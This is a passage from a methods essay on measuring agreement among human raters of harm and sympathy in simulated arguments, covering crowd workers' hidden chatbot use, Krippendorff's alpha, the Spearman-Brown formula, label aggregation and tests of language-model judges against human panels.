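At the level of chatbot use found on Prolific, chatbots would hardly raise alpha and might lower it. At the level found on Mechanical Turk, they could raise it from .44 to .69, enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard, although only about 3 percent of pairs would consist of two people giving their own views. The third row is the most awkward for anyone checking data quality, because half the ratings could come from a chatbot while alpha looks ordinary.

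An experiment by Schroeder and colleagues supports the idea that a shared source raises agreement, though the researchers supplied the model's answers openly. Without suggestions, only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five people rating the quote. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, this rose to 38 percent, although the raters had not discussed the quotes or received better guidelines.

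Secret chatbot use may have a different effect, because people who have a chatbot write their text answers don't necessarily ask it about the multiple-choice questions. Only 67 percent of the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study got an easy multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 91 percent of the others, though all the chatbots they tested answered it correctly. These participants probably clicked through such questions themselves without much care. Flagged participants in the keystroke study also answered questionnaire scales less consistently than the rest. On a 4-point rating of problematicness, such participants would behave more like random raters and lower alpha.

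A team can ask for a short written reason on some items and record keystrokes, with the raters' consent. This identifies people whose work needs a closer look, though it doesn't prove who chose the ratings. Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. On Prolific, four of 50 participants who got no such request were suspected of using AI, compared with none of 50 who got one, but this difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste is riskier. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27 percent of participants may still have used a model, and 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

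## Deciding what low-agreement ratings can support: averages, comparisons and single labels

Alpha measures how closely single ratings agree, but researchers seldom draw conclusions from single ratings. Shen and colleagues averaged each pair's ratings of a turn and compared the averages across many turns. An average is more reliable than the individual ratings in it, so an alpha of .44 can be high enough to compare two conditions even if it is too low to trust one person's rating of one turn.

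### The reliability of an average

Suppose differences between turns account for a share *r* of the variance in single ratings. The rest, 1 − *r*, comes from opinions, strictness, slips and anything else that varies between raters. Averaging the ratings of *k* independent raters leaves the first part as it was and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

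This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With *r* = .44 and two raters, it gives .88/1.44, or .61.

| Raters averaged | Single-rating reliability of .44 | Single-rating reliability of .34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .44 | .34 |
| 2 | .61 | .51 |
| 4 | .76 | .67 |
| 6 | .83 | .76 |
| 8 | .86 | .80 |

It takes six raters to pass .80 from a starting point of .44, and eight from .34.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) give this quantity its name and define it as the chance-corrected agreement between two repetitions of the averaged ratings. To test the formula, they twice had crowd workers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Alpha was .574 between single ratings and .940 between averages of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how alpha rose as more ratings were averaged.

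The formula applies to means and to intraclass correlations, which measure the share of variance that comes from the items. Hayes and Krippendorff note that alpha with the interval function equals an intraclass correlation when there are two raters. If Shen and colleagues used the nominal function, .61 and .51 are only rough guides. The raters must also work independently, so the formula doesn't apply if they consult the same chatbot.

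Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual cutoffs should apply to averages. Applying them calls for caution because the average of almost any judgment will pass with enough raters. If a single rating has a reliability of .05, the average of 76 ratings has a reliability of .80. That average is reproducible, but two people who read the same text will still disagree about it nearly as much as chance would predict.

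### Comparing two systems or conditions

Comparing means is the least demanding use of ratings, because errors on individual texts largely cancel out. Suppose two language models each write 200 dialogues. A dialogue's true score is the average rating it would get from the whole pool of raters, and the models' mean true scores differ by .40 standard deviations. The table shows the 95 percent interval a study would typically get for that difference. The last column shows the correlation the study would find between harm ratings and an exactly measured feature, such as length, if that feature's correlation with the true scores were .60.

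| Reliability of a single rating | Raters per dialogue | Interval for the difference | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | .20 to .60 | .60 |
| .44 | 2 | .15 to .65 | .47 |
| .34 | 2 | .12 to .68 | .43 |
| .34 | 8 | .18 to .62 | .54 |
| .10 | 2 | −.06 to .86 | .26 |

Noise widens the interval by a factor of 1/√*R*ₖ and multiplies the correlation by √*R*ₖ. With an *r* of .34 and two raters, the study still detects the difference, but it would need about twice as many dialogues to match the precision of perfect ratings. With an *r* of .10, it would probably miss the difference, and a team that then reported no difference between the models would be wrong.

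A difference between two models can be well established even when alpha is zero. Suppose every dialogue by one model has a true score of 2, every dialogue by the other has a true score of 3, and single ratings scatter around these scores with a standard deviation of 1. Within each model's output, alpha is about 0 because the dialogues don't differ in true score, so raters have no differences to agree on. With 100 dialogues per model and two ratings per dialogue, the interval for the difference between the models is .80 to 1.20. Pooling both models' dialogues would raise alpha only to about .20.

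This is how the backstories in *Words Like Knives* could clearly change sympathy regardless of how well raters agreed on single turns. Rating noise may also have made the turn-level effect look smaller than it is. If the pairs' averages had a reliability of about .56, midway between .61 and .51, the published Cohen's d of .23 would be about .31 without it.

*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) reports that Geiss reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Fairly weak reliability can be enough in large samples, while detecting subtle patterns in small samples requires high agreement. Larger samples do not correct errors that favour one side. If raters judge replies less harmful because they are long, and one model writes longer replies, more ratings will give a more precise estimate that is still biased in that model's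 favour.

For a comparison of means, a fixed number of ratings gives a narrower interval when it covers more texts with fewer ratings each. With an *r* of .34 and 400 ratings per model, the interval is ±.24 for 400 dialogues rated once, ±.28 for 200 rated twice and ±.44 for 50 rated eight times. A team that chooses single ratings still needs a random subset rated twice to calculate alpha.

The best split between items and raters changes when a study scores models by how closely their answers match people's ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other. When they measured each model's distance from the average human rating, adding raters per item helped more than adding items, and 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. When they counted the items on which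 each model came closer, adding items helped more.

All these calculations treat the errors as independent, but they usually aren't, because the same people rate many texts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters by resampling human ratings. They compared two artificial models, one that answered as the raters did and one that did the same but with 30 percent of its answers changed at random. On the DICES safety conversations, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of .019 for the models' difference in accuracy when the simulation ignored who had given each rating, and .045 when it kept each person's ratings together. For online comments that raters had judged in batches of 20, keeping each person's ratings together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy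 from 500 to 2,500.

The easiest precaution is to have the same raters judge both models' texts, so that each rater's strictness cancels out of the comparison. Raters can still differ in which model they prefer, and adding more texts doesn't remove that difference. If three people rate everything, the result may be precise for those three but tell us little about anyone else.

### Ranking individual texts

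A team may want to know which replies are the worst, for example to review them by hand. Errors no longer cancel across texts, so the reliability of each text's own average matters. If true scores and errors are roughly normal, the probability that the averages put two randomly chosen texts in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R_k}}{\pi}$$

With two raters, this is 79 percent when *r* is .44 and 75 percent when *r* is .34. With eight raters and an *r* of .34, it is 85 percent. Most turns in *Words Like Knives* probably got the mildest rating, so many would tie, and the formula is only a guide to the rest.

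The texts at the top of such a list are usually less extreme than they look. Suppose turns average 1.5 on the 4-point scale, and a pair of raters gives one turn an average of 3. If the pair's reliability is .51, the best estimate of the whole pool's average rating for that turn is 1.5 + .51 × (3 − 1.5), or about 2.3. A team that picks the ten worst turns and has new people rate them should expect milder ratings.

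Sparse data also make raters' rankings look more different than they are. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) had five evaluators each make 170 choices between pairs of AI-written replies to a claim. No two evaluators saw the same pair, and each saw a given reply only two or three times. The resulting rankings agreed better than chance in eight of nine conditions, and the paper reasonably argues that so few comparisons per reply would weaken agreement whatever the evaluators thought. Such a study can show that the evaluators share some standard, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting the lowest-ranked reply.

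### Giving each text one correct label

Assigning a single label to each text requires the most from the ratings, because each text must have a definite answer and the ratings must be sufficient to identify it. Suppose 60 percent of a pool of raters would call a turn harmful. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it harmful 65 percent of the time, a majority of five 68 percent, and a majority of 25 only 85 percent. Two separate panels of three would give it the same label 54 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. If 90 percent of the pool would call the turn harmful, a majority of three will do so 97 percent of the time.

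Wong and Paritosh know of no formula like Spearman-Brown for majority votes. A team with many ratings per text can instead bootstrap the ratings within each text and check how often the majority label changes.

A stable majority isn't necessarily correct. If the guidelines are prescriptive, the correct label depends on their rules, and if raters are reporting how much sympathy they feel, no label is correct for everyone. Choosing a single label after a tie also requires a policy beyond the ratings themselves. Belay and colleagues describe a dataset of posts in African languages whose creators chose "hate" whenever four raters split evenly between "hate" and another label, which may be sensible for a cautious moderation system.

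Some teams keep only the texts on which raters agree. The labels on these texts are more trustworthy, but any conclusion applies only to easy texts. Plank (2022) writes in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that models trained only on such texts can perform worse.

### When the average is nobody's view

Suppose ten people rate how problematic it is for the mother to say, "You should spend more time at home with me."

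| Ratings | Mean | Share who rate it 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five give 2, five give 3 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Five give 1, five give 4 | 2.5 | 50% |

In the second row, half the raters see a lonely mother, half see a controlling one, and nobody gives the remark a middling rating. If a study draws two raters at random from a large pool split like this, their average will be 1 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2.5 half the time. Using 2.5 as the reference label would penalise a language model for answering 1 or 4, the only ratings people give.

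*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes three psychiatrists who trained together for 90 minutes and rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on 5-point scales. One scale measured how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of an AI. On this scale, one psychiatrist gave 92 percent of responses a 2, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high score. Another accepted a suggestion to seek professional help as acknowledgment. Of the 170 responses this second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 a 2. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

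For this factor, reliability was .087 for a single psychiatrist's rating and only .223 for the average of all three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, averaging ratings from 42 psychiatrists would raise reliability above .80. That average would be reproducible, but it would still combine ratings based on incompatible rules.

Alpha for the same factor was −.203. A difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, though neither had ranked any response above another. Jafari and colleagues misread the negative value as showing that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. The small positive reliability of .087 suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings weren't opposed. A constant difference in strictness has little effect on a comparison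 of two chatbots that all three psychiatrists rated, but a judgment such as "this response meets the standard" would depend on which psychiatrist's standard was used.

It makes sense to keep the whole distribution of ratings when a decision depends on more than the typical reaction. A company may care that half of readers would find a message very harmful, even if the mean is moderate. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending the texts that divide experts most to a human reviewer, and an average can't identify those texts. The mean is enough for comparing typical reactions when ratings cluster around one point.

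Estimating a distribution takes many raters. If opinion on a turn is evenly split, the share found by ten raters has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and the share found by 100 raters has a margin of about 10. Still, in Pandita and colleagues' simulation with DICES, identifying the worse model took 1,000 ratings when they used the distribution of answers and 5,000 when they reduced each conversation to its most popular label. The 1,000 ratings came from 100 raters on just ten conversations. Ten conversations were enough because the worse model's errors were spread evenly over all of them, but a real model may fail on a few kinds of text that a sample of ten would miss.

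### Is disagreement error or information?

Alpha comes from content analysis, where researchers must show that data are reliable before they draw conclusions. Hayes and Krippendorff say that testing whether agreement is better than chance is irrelevant, because what matters is how far it falls short of perfect. In the ATLAS.ti guide, Krippendorff warns that unreliable data can lead to wrong conclusions and says that the meaning of each data point should be unambiguous.

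A newer group of writers treats disagreement as something to study. Aroyo and Welty, whose CrowdTruth project began in 2013, argued that it often reflects real ambiguity, and that this information is lost when ratings are reduced to a single label. Plank prefers the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Plank and, independently, Basile and colleagues have asked researchers to publish every rater's labels.

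Both sides qualify their positions. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient from psychological testing, as a measure of agreement, but accept it as a measure of the reliability of a mean across observers. They therefore allow that an average can be reliable when single ratings aren't. Plank distinguishes variation from errors, such as slips of attention, but calls telling them apart an open challenge. Without a way to do that, people can excuse careless work by saying that disagreement is information.

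In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) examine the assumptions behind the older practice of combining ratings and the newer one of keeping them all. They fault the older practice for confusing two meanings of "bias". A rater far from the mean is biased in the statistical sense but may know more about the subject than the others, in which case the mean is the prejudiced view. They are sympathetic to the newer approach but find gaps in it. Researchers who keep every rating still need a way to remove spam, and they rarely state which disagreements they would accept. A painting of a bird might be labelled a "painting" or a "bird" but not a "cat", and nobody has drawn that line for hate speech. These researchers also tend to explain disagreement by demographics, which account for only part of it.

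Plank and, separately, Fleisig and colleagues complain that most work on disagreement still tests its models against majority labels. A recent example is Belay and colleagues' study, which scored models by how well they predicted the majority vote. On 40 datasets, models that learned from clusters of like-minded raters did better than models trained on the majority vote. This is decent evidence that minority ratings are useful for training, but it is no evidence that the models represent minority views.

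Baden and colleagues, who are content analysts, argue that some disagreement is valid because it records a property of the text, as when a politician words a promise so that two audiences can each hear what they want. They count disagreement as valid only if it is replicable. A turn that splits one panel of 20 raters evenly should split the next panel about evenly too. If the second panel is nearly unanimous, the first split was noise or a peculiarity of those raters.

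They also point out that content analysis measures texts and deliberately sets aside what audiences make of them. In a study of readers' own feelings, each rater is closer to a survey respondent, and survey respondents aren't expected to agree. But a survey should give similar results with a new sample, and a study that rates each turn twice and is never repeated hasn't shown that its results would hold.

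### What to report

Readers can judge which of these uses the ratings support only if the study publishes enough detail. A report should contain the following.

- **Percent agreement**, with a note on whether near misses count. Alpha can mislead without it. In *TS-Skill* (2026), experts accepted or rejected questions written by three language models. The share of questions that at least 80 percent of experts accepted rose from 87.9 percent for the weakest model to 97.1 percent for the strongest, while alpha moved the other way, probably because rejections became so rare. (With about 33 questions per model, the rise means that one question instead of four fell short, which could easily be chance.)
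- **Alpha, its difference function and its confidence interval.** *ProactBench* (2026) is a good model: it gives an ordinal alpha of .69 with an interval of .60 to .76, and states that this covers items with at least two raters and comes from 10,000 resamples of the items.
- **The reliability of the average**, if the conclusions rest on averages. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing it alongside the single-rating figure. James likewise distinguishes the two kinds of intraclass correlation, and the label matters: for the psychiatrists' pooled ratings, one is .27 and the other .53.
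- **The distribution of ratings**, overall and for each system or condition. Readers can then see prevalence, and whether a middling mean hides two camps.
- **The number of raters per item and of items per rater.** Fleisig and colleagues recommend capping the latter, since a few prolific raters can otherwise supply most of a dataset.
- **Exclusions**, of raters and of items, with the reasons and with alpha before and after. Shen and colleagues kept only believable dialogues for their later analyses, and their tests imply that 234 of the 240 versions remained, so the effect on alpha was probably small. It would be much larger in a study that dropped a third of its raters.
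- **Each rater's individual ratings**, under anonymous identifiers that stay the same across items. With these, other researchers can recalculate alpha with another difference function, separate strictness from opinion, or look for camps. If privacy prevents full release, Plank suggests publishing them for at least a small subset.

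## Testing an automated judge against people who disagree

An automated judge is a language model that rates text in place of people. Researchers usually test one by combining several people's ratings of each item into a reference label, then checking how often the model matches it. If the people disagreed, a low match rate can result from unreliable labels as well as from the model's errors.

### Model scores in the simulated arguments

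Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick rate turns on the 4-point scale of problematicness. The models saw each turn alone, with the rest of the conversation, or with the conversation and the backstory. Each reference label was the average of two people's ratings. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Model | Backstory | Turn alone | With conversation | With backstory too |
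|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Negative | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | Positive | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama 4 | Negative | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Llama 4 | Positive | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Negative | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Positive | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores are also hard to interpret, because Shen and colleagues do not report how a person would score on the same task.

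Invented data can show how much the labels might matter. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 turns and reach the published agreement of .80 for negative backstories, with a nominal alpha of .44. In the table below, rows show the lower of their two ratings for each turn and columns show the higher.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 715 | 95 | 40 | 15 |
| **2** | | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| **3** | | | 30 | 15 |
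| **4** | | | | 20 |

The average ends in .5 on 150 of these turns, and Shen and colleagues do not say how they converted such averages into four classes. If a team rounds up, 170 turns get the label 2, though both raters chose 2 on only 35 of them. A model that reproduced every rounded-up label would have an F1 of only 70 against labels made by rounding the same averages down.

That figure assumes that the team calculated F1 for each point on the scale and took the plain average. One rater scored against the other would then get 55, so the best model's 53 would be close to human level. But if the team weighted each point by its frequency, the rater would get 80 and every model would be far behind. Shen and colleagues do not say which average they used, and the choice matters more than any difference between their models.

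The labels were the same whether or not a model saw the backstory, so Llama's fall from 52.8 to 37.4 comes from the model or its prompt. With negative backstories, Llama also rated turns .25 points higher than people did on average, and Gemini .10 points higher. Random errors in the labels are unlikely to explain these differences, because they would mostly have cancelled out in the averages.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated negative backstories as excuses and so underrated harmful remarks. This explanation fits badly with the models' ratings, which were too high. The prompt may have caused the high ratings, since it contained three examples of remarks from speakers with an unfavourable history, all rated 4.

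### Averaging scores instead of ratings

A team can avoid the rounding problem by scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend this for subjective judgments, and their argument also applies to larger panels. Suppose 60 percent of a pool of raters would call each turn harmful, and a model calls every turn harmful. The model agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60 percent of the time. Scored against the majority vote of a large panel, it would get nearly 100 percent, even though 40 percent of raters disagree with it on each turn.

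They give the same advice when a correct answer exists but mistakes on obvious items do more damage than mistakes on borderline ones. Most ratings of harm probably fit this case. If every mistake is equally bad, the model should be tested against the correct answers. When nobody knows those answers, Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score, or even to rank two models correctly.

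### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although researchers sometimes treat agreement between people as the highest score a model could reach. This is possible because a rater who is compared with another rater brings their own quirks. Suppose that on every turn 70 percent of raters would give one answer and 30 percent the other. Two random raters would agree 58 percent of the time (.7² + .3²), while a model that always gives the more common answer would agree with a random rater 70 percent of the time.

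A model can agree with human ratings more closely than people agree with each other, but there is still a limit. If a single rating has a reliability of .44, one rater's scores correlate at .44 with another's and at .52 with the average of two others. A model that exactly predicted the whole pool's average rating of each turn would correlate at .78 with the average of two raters (the square root of .61, the reliability of that two-rater average), and no model could be expected to do better.

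A model can therefore beat every individual rater just by summarizing the group well. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove that a judge gets the top score on their measure if it always gives the majority answer or, when they measure error by distance, the mean rating.

### The alternative annotator test

A fair human baseline is one rater scored against the others, with the model scored against those same others. Calderon and colleagues turn this comparison into a test for whether a model can replace a rater:

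1. Hold out one rater.
2. On each item, measure how well the model and the held-out rater each match the remaining raters.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the held-out rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. They suggest .1 for crowd workers, .15 for trained raters and .2 for experts.
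5. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Here is an example with three crowd workers and five turns of a quarrel.

| Turn | Ida | Jon | Kim | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test first holds out Ida and counts how many of Jon's and Kim's ratings she and the model each match exactly on each turn. The model does better than Ida on turns 2 and 5, Ida does better on turn 4, and they tie on turns 1 and 3. The model therefore does at least as well as Ida on .8 of the turns, and Ida does at least as well as the model on .6. Five turns are too few for a significance test, but with 100 turns in the same proportions, the model would clearly beat Ida (t = −4.0 with an allowance, ε, of .1). It would tie with Kim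 on every turn, which counts as a win because of the allowance, and lose to Jon. It would pass with two wins out of three.

But the model gave a 2 to turn 4, the only turn that everyone else thought was seriously problematic. Exact matching penalizes this no more than a near miss. If the team measures distance instead, Kim also scores better than the model, and the model fails. The scoring rule matters here much as the difference function does for alpha, and a team should choose it before seeing the results.

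Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough. With two raters, the test only shows which of them the model resembles more, so the ratings in *Words Like Knives* are a weak basis for it.

Six models were tested on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. When the models judged AI-written emotional support for queer young people, all of them did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten aspects. Those four often called for emotional or contextual understanding.

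A judge can also pass because one score is very common. People gave 89 percent of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on this aspect because it gave the top score about as often, while the larger models gave it less often and failed. Across all aspects, Mistral 7B's ratings of the summaries correlated at only .12 with people's.

### How many raters is a model worth?

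A pass doesn't show how much better the model is than a single rater. Resnick and colleagues measure this with *rater equivalence*, the size of the human panel that would do as well as the model. They use one rater's label for each item as the standard and score both the model and panels of one, two, three or more other raters against it. They repeat this with different raters as the standard and average the scores for each panel size.

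In the earlier pool, 70 percent of raters give the more common answer. If the model gives that answer on 80 percent of turns and panels decide by majority vote, the expected agreement with one more rater is as follows.

| Who judges | Agreement with one further rater |
|---|---|
| One rater | 58.0% |
| Majority of three | 61.4% |
| The model | 62.0% |
| Majority of five | 63.5% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 70.0% |

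The model's score of 62 percent matches what a panel of more than four people would be expected to get, so it is better than it sounds. (A panel of four that breaks ties at random does as well as a panel of three, and interpolating linearly between the scores for panels of four and five gives 4.3 raters.) If a company's alternative is to have one person read each message, this model would be an improvement.

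The result depends on how the panel combines its labels, and Resnick and colleagues warn that a poor method makes the model look better than it is. The comparison also requires many ratings per turn. With only two, one has to serve as the standard, which leaves one to compare with the model, so the study can show only whether the model is better or worse than one person.

### Replacing one rating with the model's

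In crowd studies, different people usually rate different items, so you can't follow one rater through the whole dataset. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces individual ratings instead of raters. It draws three human ratings per item, calculates alpha, then replaces one rating per item with the model's and recalculates alpha. A bootstrap over the items shows how uncertain the change is. The model passes if the increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is reliably less than 10%. If the human alpha is .44, the mixed alpha must be reliably above .384.

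They tested 18 models, including some newer than those in *Words Like Knives* but not the very latest, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the default prompt. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel contain the model, so we can estimate the agreement between the model and one person, which is in the last column. This estimate assumes that the model uses each rating about as often as people do.

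| What is rated | Alpha, people only | Alpha, one person replaced | Implied alpha, model and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | .20 | .14 | .11 |
| Persuasion | .31 | .06 | −.07 |
| Moral judgments of real-life anecdotes | .38 | .45 | .49 |
| Abuse in conversations with AI | .72 | .73 | .74 |
| Loneliness | .90 | .57 | .41 |

The moral judgments are the closest of these tasks to ratings of blame. People agree only modestly about them, but Gemini agrees with a person better than another person does. On loneliness, where people agree best, Gemini does much worse than a person, and no model passed. Agreement among people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can replace one of them, so each task needs its own test.

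For sympathy in the Icelandic comments, kappa between people and the model was .24, well below either published alpha for people (.83 and .53). If the raters labelled condolences and the model labelled compassion in general, each could have been applying a clear but different standard. Agreement was better in Kumar's study of empathy, where models came close to the experts' level and did better than crowd workers.

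### When a pass means little

If people hardly agree with one another, replacing a person with a model can't lower their agreement much. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random begins to pass the replacement test once human alpha falls below .1. They recommend the test only when human alpha is at least .2.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* used an earlier test of this kind on GPT-4o mini, and its results illustrate the problem.

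| Ratings | Alpha, people only | One person replaced by the model | One person replaced by random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | .199 | .199 | .164 |
| Truth of political statements | .098 | .100 | .090 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements. The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking. It also says that replacing people with the model lowered reliability, but average alpha rose slightly. The group had 43 people and an alpha of .098, and even random labels lowered alpha by only .008. Alpha in such data is too insensitive to show whether the model judges political statements as people do, so the failure is weak evidence that it doesn't.

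### Judging when several ratings are acceptable

In the tests so far, a model scores better when it follows the view that raters share. Omar and colleagues found that adding the model raised alpha in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. This is welcome if the disagreement was error, but in a study of how differently readers feel about a character, a model that raises agreement hides the differences being studied.

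Omar and colleagues offer two variants for this purpose. In one, a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the allowance. In the other, it has to pass separately within each group of raters. On the DICES safety conversations, four models passed with the whole pool of raters when each used its best prompt. Only Google's Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of the 13 demographic groups tested, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. DICES had only 22 Latinx raters, so the failures may reflect those individuals more than Latinx readers in general.

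The model can instead predict how ratings will be distributed. A common score for such predictions is cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each human rating. Lower scores are better. If half of the raters give the mother's remark a 1 and half give it a 4, the cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each of those ratings a probability of 0.5.

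| Model's prediction | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are divided | .50 | .00 | .00 | .50 | 0.69 |
| Raters are mostly in the middle | .10 | .40 | .40 | .10 | 2.30 |

Both predictions have a mean of 2.5, so a comparison of means would not separate them.

This method doesn't need dozens of raters for every turn, because a team can score predictions against one rater at a time and average over many turns. This works because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. With two raters per turn, a team can't measure how opinion divides on a particular remark, but over a thousand turns it can tell which of two models predicts such divisions better.

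A team can estimate the probabilities by running the judge many times and counting how often it gives each answer. The answers vary because of how the model samples its words. This variation might resemble the spread of human opinion, but the team would have to test that.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Repeated runs of the same judge can differ a lot. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times with identical prompts and settings, and calculated alpha between the runs.

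| Judge | Is a summary factually consistent? | Which of two chatbots is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .33 | .27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | .63 | .51 |
| Qwen3 32B | .79 | .56 |

On the chatbot comparisons, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61 percent of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar inconsistency in 12 judges that rated single responses. Over ten runs, even the best judges gave a rating other than their most common one about a quarter of the time.

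The newer model in Haldar and Hockenmaier's comparison was the most consistent, so today's strongest models may well do better than these figures. In 2026, however, the models in Shvets's study still changed some of their labels between readings. Anyone using a current model should run it several times on a sample of their own items, which costs little.

Setting a model's temperature to 0, as Shen and colleagues did, makes it choose its most likely words and removes most of this variation. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that this lowers agreement with human labels, but in their factual consistency results it made little difference for Qwen3, whose balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 79.2 percent without sampling and 79.4 percent in a typical single run. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to 80.6 percent and improved the other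 two models by about two and a half points. Combining several runs is therefore worthwhile, while setting the temperature to 0 mainly hides the judge's uncertainty.

Even perfectly consistent ratings may not be valid. A judge that only counts swear words will give the same text the same rating every time. On news summaries, Han and Kim's models came to agree more with one another, but their agreement with experts did not detectably improve.

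Agreement with people is better evidence, but it can't reveal mistakes that people and the model share. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right on 90 percent of items. A model that is always right scores 90 percent against these labels, but a model that is right on only 80 percent can get the same score if it repeats every human mistake and adds its own on another 10 percent of items. Adding raters who make the same mistakes won't separate the two models. For harm, a team could write its own test items, such as polite threats and friendly remarks full of swearing, and see whether the judge and the raters can tell them apart.
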